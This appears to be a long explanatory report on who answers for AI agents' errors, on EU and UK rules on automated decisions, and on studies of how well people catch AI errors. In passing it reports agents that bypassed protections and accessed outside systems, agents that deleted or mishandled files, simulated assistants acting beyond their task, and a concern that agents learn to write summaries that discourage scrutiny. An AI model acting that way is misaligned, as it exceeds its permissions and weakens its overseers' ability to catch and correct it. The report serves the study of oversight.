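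In one example, the head of a research group has an agent that manages her correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She does not approve any of these refusals, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The students can still ask her for an explanation, because she set the agent's goals and limits, decided when it should consult her, and could review the results and change the instructions.

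Baum and colleagues call this "strict" answerability because it holds even if she took every reasonable precaution. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. They had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply, following earlier work by Kiener, that she had the opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

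This reply is convincing when the owner really had that opportunity. Suppose a manager takes over Air Canada's chatbot on Monday, with no budget for tests and no permission to change its replies, and the chatbot misleads a passenger on Tuesday. The manager had almost no way to take precautions, so on this reasoning has little to answer for, and much less than the executive who assigned the role without the means to perform it.

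Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If an agent ignores a limit that its owner set properly, the supplier must explain why the software failed, and the owner must explain why they chose it and what they did to check it. If nobody controlled the whole outcome, that is a good reason not to blame one person for all of it, but the owner must still explain their part. Britain's rules for senior bank managers are narrower, since a penalty requires proof that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

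Air Canada and a supplier could each owe Moffatt a full explanation, but Moffatt should receive the $650.88 only once. Baum and colleagues leave compensation to other rules. Their account also covers a single person supervising agents, and they say that applying it to institutions, or to several people who share oversight, needs further work. Most companies that deploy agents fall into one of those categories, so the account supports having a named owner but doesn't settle how a large company should organise this.

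When many people are answerable, each can also send the customer to the next. A named owner can prevent this by being the first who has to answer to the customer, and by getting explanations from the supplier and the other teams. To do this, the owner needs the power to change or stop the agent, a contractual right to the supplier's logs and the authority to pay refunds. They also need few enough agents to read a sample of their work every week, which is possible with three, but an owner of 300 will mostly be approving work they haven't read.

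## The right to human review in European and British law

Under European and British data protection law, people who are refused a loan by software can in many cases insist that a person reconsider the refusal. The EU's AI Act will also impose duties on the companies that build and use such software, but the duties for credit decisions do not start until December 2027.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

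The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as significantly. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

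There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract exception has to show that it needed full automation, which is harder than showing that automation was cheaper.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must let the person affected obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they often need before they can contest a decision.

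### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved, and sends the score to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

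The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Its effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that receives a poor score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

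The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not have demanded the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it generally doesn't have that information.

The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Scoring of this kind is prohibited unless an exception applies, and the only possible basis for one was a German statute on credit scores. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether that statute qualified, and the CJEU noted that court's serious doubts.

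### Why a clerk's signature may not change the result

If a clerk at the bank signs every refusal, the signature might make the refusal a human decision. The score is still automated, because software calculated it before the clerk opened the file, and Article 22 still covers it if it plays a "determining role" in the refusal.

Whether the credit score plays that role depends on how the bank uses it. If clerks refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores, the score practically determines the outcome, whoever signs the decision. If they study payslips and rent payments and lend to 300 of the 1,000, it is much harder to argue that the score determines the outcome. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so banks and regulators have to judge the cases in between.

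The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. When a bank's own agent produces the rating, the argument about missing information is weaker, because the bank can explain its own system. But the CJEU was also worried that organisations could get around Article 22 by treating the automated part as mere preparation. A bank could do the same internally by having an agent rate applicants and a clerk confirm the ratings.

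The ruling is awkward for someone in OQ's position. If she obtains human intervention from the credit agency, its staff can correct the score but cannot grant the loan, so she has to take the corrected score back to the bank.

### Britain's reform

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

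A British organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it automates a significant decision. It can, for example, rely on its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the effect on the person. But decisions that use sensitive data still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Organisations also cannot automate decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of pre-approved public purposes for which they do not have to weigh the effect on individuals.

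For an ordinary loan, the reform probably matters less than the ICO's description suggests. A lender in the EU can often use the contract exception or ask for consent, and then owes the applicant much the same safeguards as a British lender. EU and British law differ more when neither a contract nor consent applies, such as when a company rates people who have never dealt with it.

British law also relies more on people to complain. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that breaks it acts unlawfully even if nobody objects. A British company may automate the decision if it offers the safeguards, and a mistake will often stand until the affected person notices and contests it.

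### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under the new British articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same definition applies to the police under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, but there the decision must have an adverse effect.

The ICO explains the phrase in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making). Under this guidance, reviewers should consider the data and factors behind each decision and understand the system's logic and limits. They need the authority to change the result, and they must use it before the decision takes effect. The organisation should keep a record of what they did.

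Reviewers should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which does count. In another, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and the decision is solely automated because nobody looks at a case unless the customer complains.

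Utah's prescribing trials show how demanding the British test is. Physicians' prior approval in the first phase could pass if the physicians really examine each case, but their reviews in the later phases would fail because they come too late.

Software makes no separate decision when it applies a fixed rule written by a person, such as a bank managers' rule that nobody under 18 may borrow. An agent told to refuse "risky" applicants does make a decision, because it has to evaluate each person.

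The draft may change. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 and planned to finish it that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to the same article. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more weight than guidance. Clearer rules would help, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

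### The right to a review afterwards

British law distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which the affected person requests afterwards. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026) sets out what this means for a refused loan. The applicant may need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors counted against them. A general privacy notice is not enough. The reviewer must be able to change the decision. They should see all the data the system used and any new evidence from the applicant. The lender has one month to act on the request, or up to three if the case is complex.

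The ICO also asks organisations to monitor the results of these reviews. If reviewers often overturn the system's decisions, the system probably has a fault that may also have affected people who never complained.

These rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which can have a perverse effect. If a bank persuades the regulator that its clerk was meaningfully involved, it no longer owes the applicant a human review under Article 22C. An applicant whose file a clerk barely read could therefore be worse off than one whose file no clerk read. The main protection against this is the ICO's insistence on meaningful human involvement in every case.

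### Who controls an agent's data

Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. When a bank uses an AI agent for loan applications, the bank, the agent's vendor, the model's developer and the suppliers of the agent's tools may each influence what happens to an applicant's data.

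The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, stresses that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, even if they try to blame the agent. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost. The ICO's *Next steps* states that the report describes early thinking and is not formal guidance.

In October the ICO published a call for evidence on agents, which creates no new obligations (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Some developers had told the ICO that they were controllers only for building, maintaining and securing their systems, and that other companies were responsible for later uses. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO wants organisations to interpret "controller" broadly. A company that sets an agent's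 permissions and access controls may be helping to decide how the agent uses data, and may therefore be a controller. For example, a vendor that chooses which databases its loan agent can search may share responsibility with the bank.

The ICO also wants deployers to register each agent to an owner, with a stated purpose and a fixed set of permissions. In October it confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

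### How much an agent may collect

Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In its January report, the ICO applies this to agents and states that an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The ICO likens this to the principle of least privilege.

Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that agents perform better when they have access to more data. This is a reasonable objection, since an agent that assesses a loan may need two years of account history to tell a single bad month from a recurring problem. But the bank should be able to explain why it needs two years, and it cannot justify access to an applicant's social media in the same way.

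Agents can also infer new data. An account history may include payments to a clinic or a trade union. If the agent infers an illness or union membership from these and uses it in the decision, the rules on sensitive data apply, even though the bank never asked about either. The ICO advises organisations to assess this risk before deployment and to consider technical limits on what an agent can infer.

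An agent also can't freely reuse the personal data it finds, because spotting a new use for the data doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose. A customer's instruction to an agent is not a legal basis for everything the agent then does, and different stages of a task may need different legal bases. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) points out that it is still an open question how controllers can follow such rules when they don't know in advance what an agent will collect. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026).

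### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about the person supervising the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems and, unlike Singapore's framework, is binding. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

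As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

An additional rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly accept 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second person can see that the first has agreed. EU or national lawmakers can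 waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if they consider the check disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would break the oversight requirement if it bought a loan agent and assigned an untrained temporary worker to supervise it without the power to overrule it, even if the agent had a good stop button.

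*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A customer service agent that handles refunds is normally not high-risk, unless a company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to their postponement on 29 June 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

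### One loan application, step by step

Suppose Nadia applies to a bank for €12,000 to buy a van. The bank's AI agent reads her application and account history, buys a score from a credit agency and searches public court records. It finds an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. The agent therefore lowers its rating of Nadia from 71 to 38, below the 50 the bank requires. A clerk sees "38, refuse" on the screen and confirms the refusal within 90 seconds. Nadia asks why, learns of the debt and sends proof that it isn't hers. A second employee removes the record, and the bank grants the loan.

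| Step | In the EU | In Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads her application and account history | GDPR: legal basis, stated purpose, no unnecessary data | Same principles in the UK GDPR |
| It searches court records | Also accuracy, and a duty to tell her about data from other sources | Same |
| The credit agency supplies a score | Article 22 covers the score if the bank draws strongly on it | Articles 22A to 22D may cover it |
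| The agent rates her and the clerk confirms | Article 22 if the clerk's role is a formality; AI Act Articles 14 and 26 from 2 December 2027 | Articles 22A to 22D unless the clerk's involvement is meaningful |
| The bank explains the refusal | Information about the logic, if Article 22 applies | Article 22C: information about this decision |
| A person reviews it | Article 22: human intervention | Article 22C: human intervention |
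| The bank corrects its records | Right to have inaccurate data corrected | Same |

In Britain, the credit score is the step in a lending decision whose legal status is least certain. The SCHUFA judgment came after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. The credit agency might argue that it only supplies information and that the bank makes the decision.

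The clerk had the authority to approve the loan but saw only the agent's conclusion. Under the ICO's draft, that is very unlikely to count as meaningful involvement, because the clerk did not consider the data behind the rating. Nadia therefore keeps her right to a review. If the clerk had opened the court record and missed the wrong date of birth, the bank could reasonably claim that a person had made the decision. Nadia would then have to use her separate right to correct inaccurate data, and the bank could fix the record without reconsidering the loan.

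The AI Act would help with the explanation once its high-risk rules apply. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain harmful decisions. This right applies whether or not a human took part, so Nadia would have it even if a careful clerk had been involved in the decision.

The review worked because the bank told Nadia about the debt. If it had told her only that her rating was too low, she would not have known what to correct, and the second employee would probably have looked at the same false record and agreed with the refusal.

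### Why agents strain these rules

The law applies to decisions, but an agent may take dozens of small steps, and the one that determines the outcome may look trivial. In Nadia's case it was the assumption that two women with the same name were the same person. A clerk who reviews only the final rating will miss it. The ICO therefore expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and warns that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful.

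Reviewing every step would be impractical. If the agent takes 40 steps for each application and a clerk needs 15 seconds to check one, each application takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing 1,000 applications a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 clerks working eight hours each. If clerks checked only three steps, such as the identity match, the score and the final rating, they would need 12.5 hours, which two clerks could manage. The ICO similarly suggests involving people at "critical moments". But the bank has to choose those moments in advance, and an agent that plans its own steps may make its worst mistake at one the bank didn't choose.

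Speed also makes the stop button less useful. If the agent finishes Nadia's application in 20 seconds, nobody will stop it halfway through, just as nobody could stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

An automated decision can cause harm before a person reviews it. One of the ICO's examples is a bank account frozen automatically on suspicion of fraud. A reviewer may release the money a month later, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Wrong information can also spread. The January report describes a lettings agent that assesses a tenant using incorrect data from many sources, which makes the original error hard to find. If Nadia's bank had shared the false debt with other lenders, correcting its own file would not have been enough.

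Researchers disagree about how poorly the AI Act handles this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it was written for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and separate roles for each company, and find its oversight rules ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers agents in principle and that providers mostly lack practical instructions. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. Both views fit Nadia's case, because the bank's duties are fairly clear but Article 14 does not specify which of the 40 steps a person should see.

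### When overseers take the blame

The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that human overseers may take the blame for failures they cannot prevent. This could happen under Article 14. If Nadia complains, the bank can point out that a trained clerk had the power to override the rating and did not use it. The clerk's name on the refusal is more visible than the 90 seconds and the missing court record.

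The AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, and the GDPR's mostly on controllers, so a regulator would normally pursue the bank rather than the clerk. But the bank can still discipline the clerk, and the record of human involvement that the ICO recommends could be used as evidence against the clerk. The record would be fairer if it also showed what was on the screen and how long the clerk had to review it.

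One proposed remedy is to rely less on the overseer. Nannini and colleagues want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the language model, and want providers to list every action the agent can take, every connected system and everyone it may affect. A bank that did this might have blocked the search of court records, or required a matching date of birth before the agent could use a record. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The provider would have to change such an agent or keep it off the market, because adding a human reviewer would not solve the problem.

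Gardhouse and colleagues look to public authorities instead. They argue that occasional checks don't enable regulators to oversee agents or intervene when necessary, and that effective supervision needs technical expertise and money that governments struggle to provide. A regulator with access to a bank's refusals could find a pattern of mistaken identities that no single clerk would see, and would be better able than the clerk to make the bank fix it.

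Neither remedy removes the bank's incentive to add a clerk for appearances. The ICO's test of meaningful involvement does more to reduce that incentive, if the regulator enforces the test. A bank whose clerks merely confirm ratings would have to treat its refusals as automated, explain them and pay for proper reviews on request. It would save money on those reviews only if it gave its clerks the time, information and authority to decide.

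## How well people catch AI errors

The British test of meaningful human involvement assumes that a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will notice a mistake. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed between 40% and 86% of the errors and unrequested actions researchers showed them. Studies of earlier decision aids, which advise people but do not act, have had more mixed results. Doctors often follow wrong advice, but in the largest trial, AI support helped radiologists detect more cancers.

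### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Suppose a clerk used to assess loan applications every day and now confirms an agent's assessments. After two years the clerk may have forgotten how to read an unusual payslip. If the agent passes on only the hardest cases, the clerk will need that skill more than before.

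Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop in which developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents, but tired supervisors tend to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, later versions may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

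Their position paper argues for a view and reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence it cites comes from research on older kinds of automation or other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Its evidence on coding agents comes partly from developers' complaints about dull work and from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who criticise oversight research for using mostly artificial tasks or staying conceptual.

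The evidence that people miss AI agents' errors is much stronger than the evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at catching them. An experiment lasting an afternoon can show how many errors people miss, but to show that supervising agents causes a decline, researchers would have to test the same people again after months of the work.

### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made an error that failed the automatic checks. In the other two it made a "silent" error, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

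Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seems to have made people careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Across the whole study, participants caught about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure as after one.

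The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, probably far more often than a current agent's would be. Rarer errors may be harder to stay alert for. But developers working on their own projects know the code better and have more to lose.

### Permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a larger test of this kind of prior approval, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

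Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic ran the study to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, so developers guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. A plan is also easier to have an opinion about, and a user may reject a safe one because they want something else.

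*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten. That group blocked 54% of the seven.

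A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, though "never" was also an option. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups. Yan assigned all the later participants to this group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

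Some of the seven actions were arguably welcome, so the blocking rates probably understate how well people protected what they cared about. For example, of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to.

### Supervision outside the laboratory

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents that steered X-ray measurements and analysed the results. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents also caught errors, including some that the person missed.

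The person's contribution was more valuable than it looks from those percentages. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one type of structure in the sample, which led the agents to find a bias in how they chose where to measure. In another, the measurement positions stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. A reviewer who approved the measurements one at a time could easily have missed both problems, because they showed up only in the overall pattern.

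Some prompts don't give even an attentive reviewer the information needed to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reviewers who see only the command lack observation, one of the four conditions for effective oversight that Passi and Singh list.

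### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a figure of over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user), and experienced users in about 9%.

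Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to intervening only when needed. That can be an improvement. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, of which two are risky. A user who checks every command for five seconds spends more than eight minutes, but only five seconds on each risky one. A user who checks only the risky commands, for two minutes each, spends about half as long overall and examines them far more closely. But this works only if the user, or some software, can identify the risky commands. Another user may turn off approvals out of boredom and ignore the agent while it works, and Anthropic's data would show both users approving less.

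The data on interruptions don't show which explanation is right. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Experienced users also left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Users who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

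Data on Anthropic's staff provide some evidence for the favourable explanation. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, the agent improved over those months, and a successful task can still contain an error nobody noticed.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents did not help people catch silent errors, which supports this argument.

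Knowledge of the subject may matter more than familiarity with the tool. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, users with expert knowledge of the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The size of this gap is uncertain because a model rated the users' expertise and the outcomes from the transcripts.

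### Wrong advice from medical AI

Medical researchers have measured automation bias in more detail, but mostly with systems that only advise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that doctors can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic, because no real AI was involved and the error rate was far higher than in systems doctors use.

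*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss something the system did not flag. A small British study of ten breast-screening readers found a large increase in errors of omission when they used AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the prompts.

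People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

A more accurate system can help much more than it harms, even when people rarely correct its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. Among 5,264 readings with AI, the diagnosis changed from wrong to right in 477 and from right to wrong in 32. The AI was wrong in 120 readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis, though in 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI.

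Results were worse on a different task in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

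### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Two studies of colonoscopy tested whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible polyps on the screen. The AI is a decision aid, since the doctor still controls the camera and decides what to remove.

A Polish study published in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres. Sánchez reports that the study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. All were done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% of those after (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

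This design cannot prove that AI caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months might explain the result. Doctors may also have tended to use AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas. The remaining patients would then have had fewer adenomas to find, and the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for several differences between patients, but could not adjust for those they had not recorded.

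A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

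| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some colonoscopies when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It would still matter to a patient whose doctor normally uses AI but has to work without it because the system is down.

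The Norwegian trial also could not rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and some less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. Agents could have a larger effect than either study measured, because a doctor with AI prompts still performs the whole examination, whereas a developer with a coding agent may write almost no code for months.

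### More cancers found with less reading

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of mammography screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI gave each scan a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that low- and intermediate-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and that the AI also supported the radiologists' decisions.

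Sánchez reports that screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In interim results from about the first 80,000 women, the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. For example, if one radiologist reads 90 of every 100 scans and two read the other ten, they do 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read every scan.

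This result shows that a screening programme can use AI to direct radiologists' attention and get better results from less work. A radiologist still read every scan, including those the AI rated low-risk. The result does not show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors, because the trial did not compare them with AI alone and cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the decision support. The trial covered one country and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers doctors treated.

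AI support can also make radiologists less likely to find cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. With AI, they caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, but correctly cleared 86% of the cancer-free examinations, up from 67%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it. They made fewer mistakes overall, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, and the researchers had set the AI's threshold for those conditions, so the balance between missed cancers and false alarms could be different there.

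### Adding a person to a better system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A person who cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong can make the results worse, like the clerk who checked an accurate refund agent.

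Sánchez reports a later trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small, used an old model, and did not test why the physicians gained so little from it.

These experiments concern decision aids. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands provides a newer comparison for agents, because both the testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

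| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

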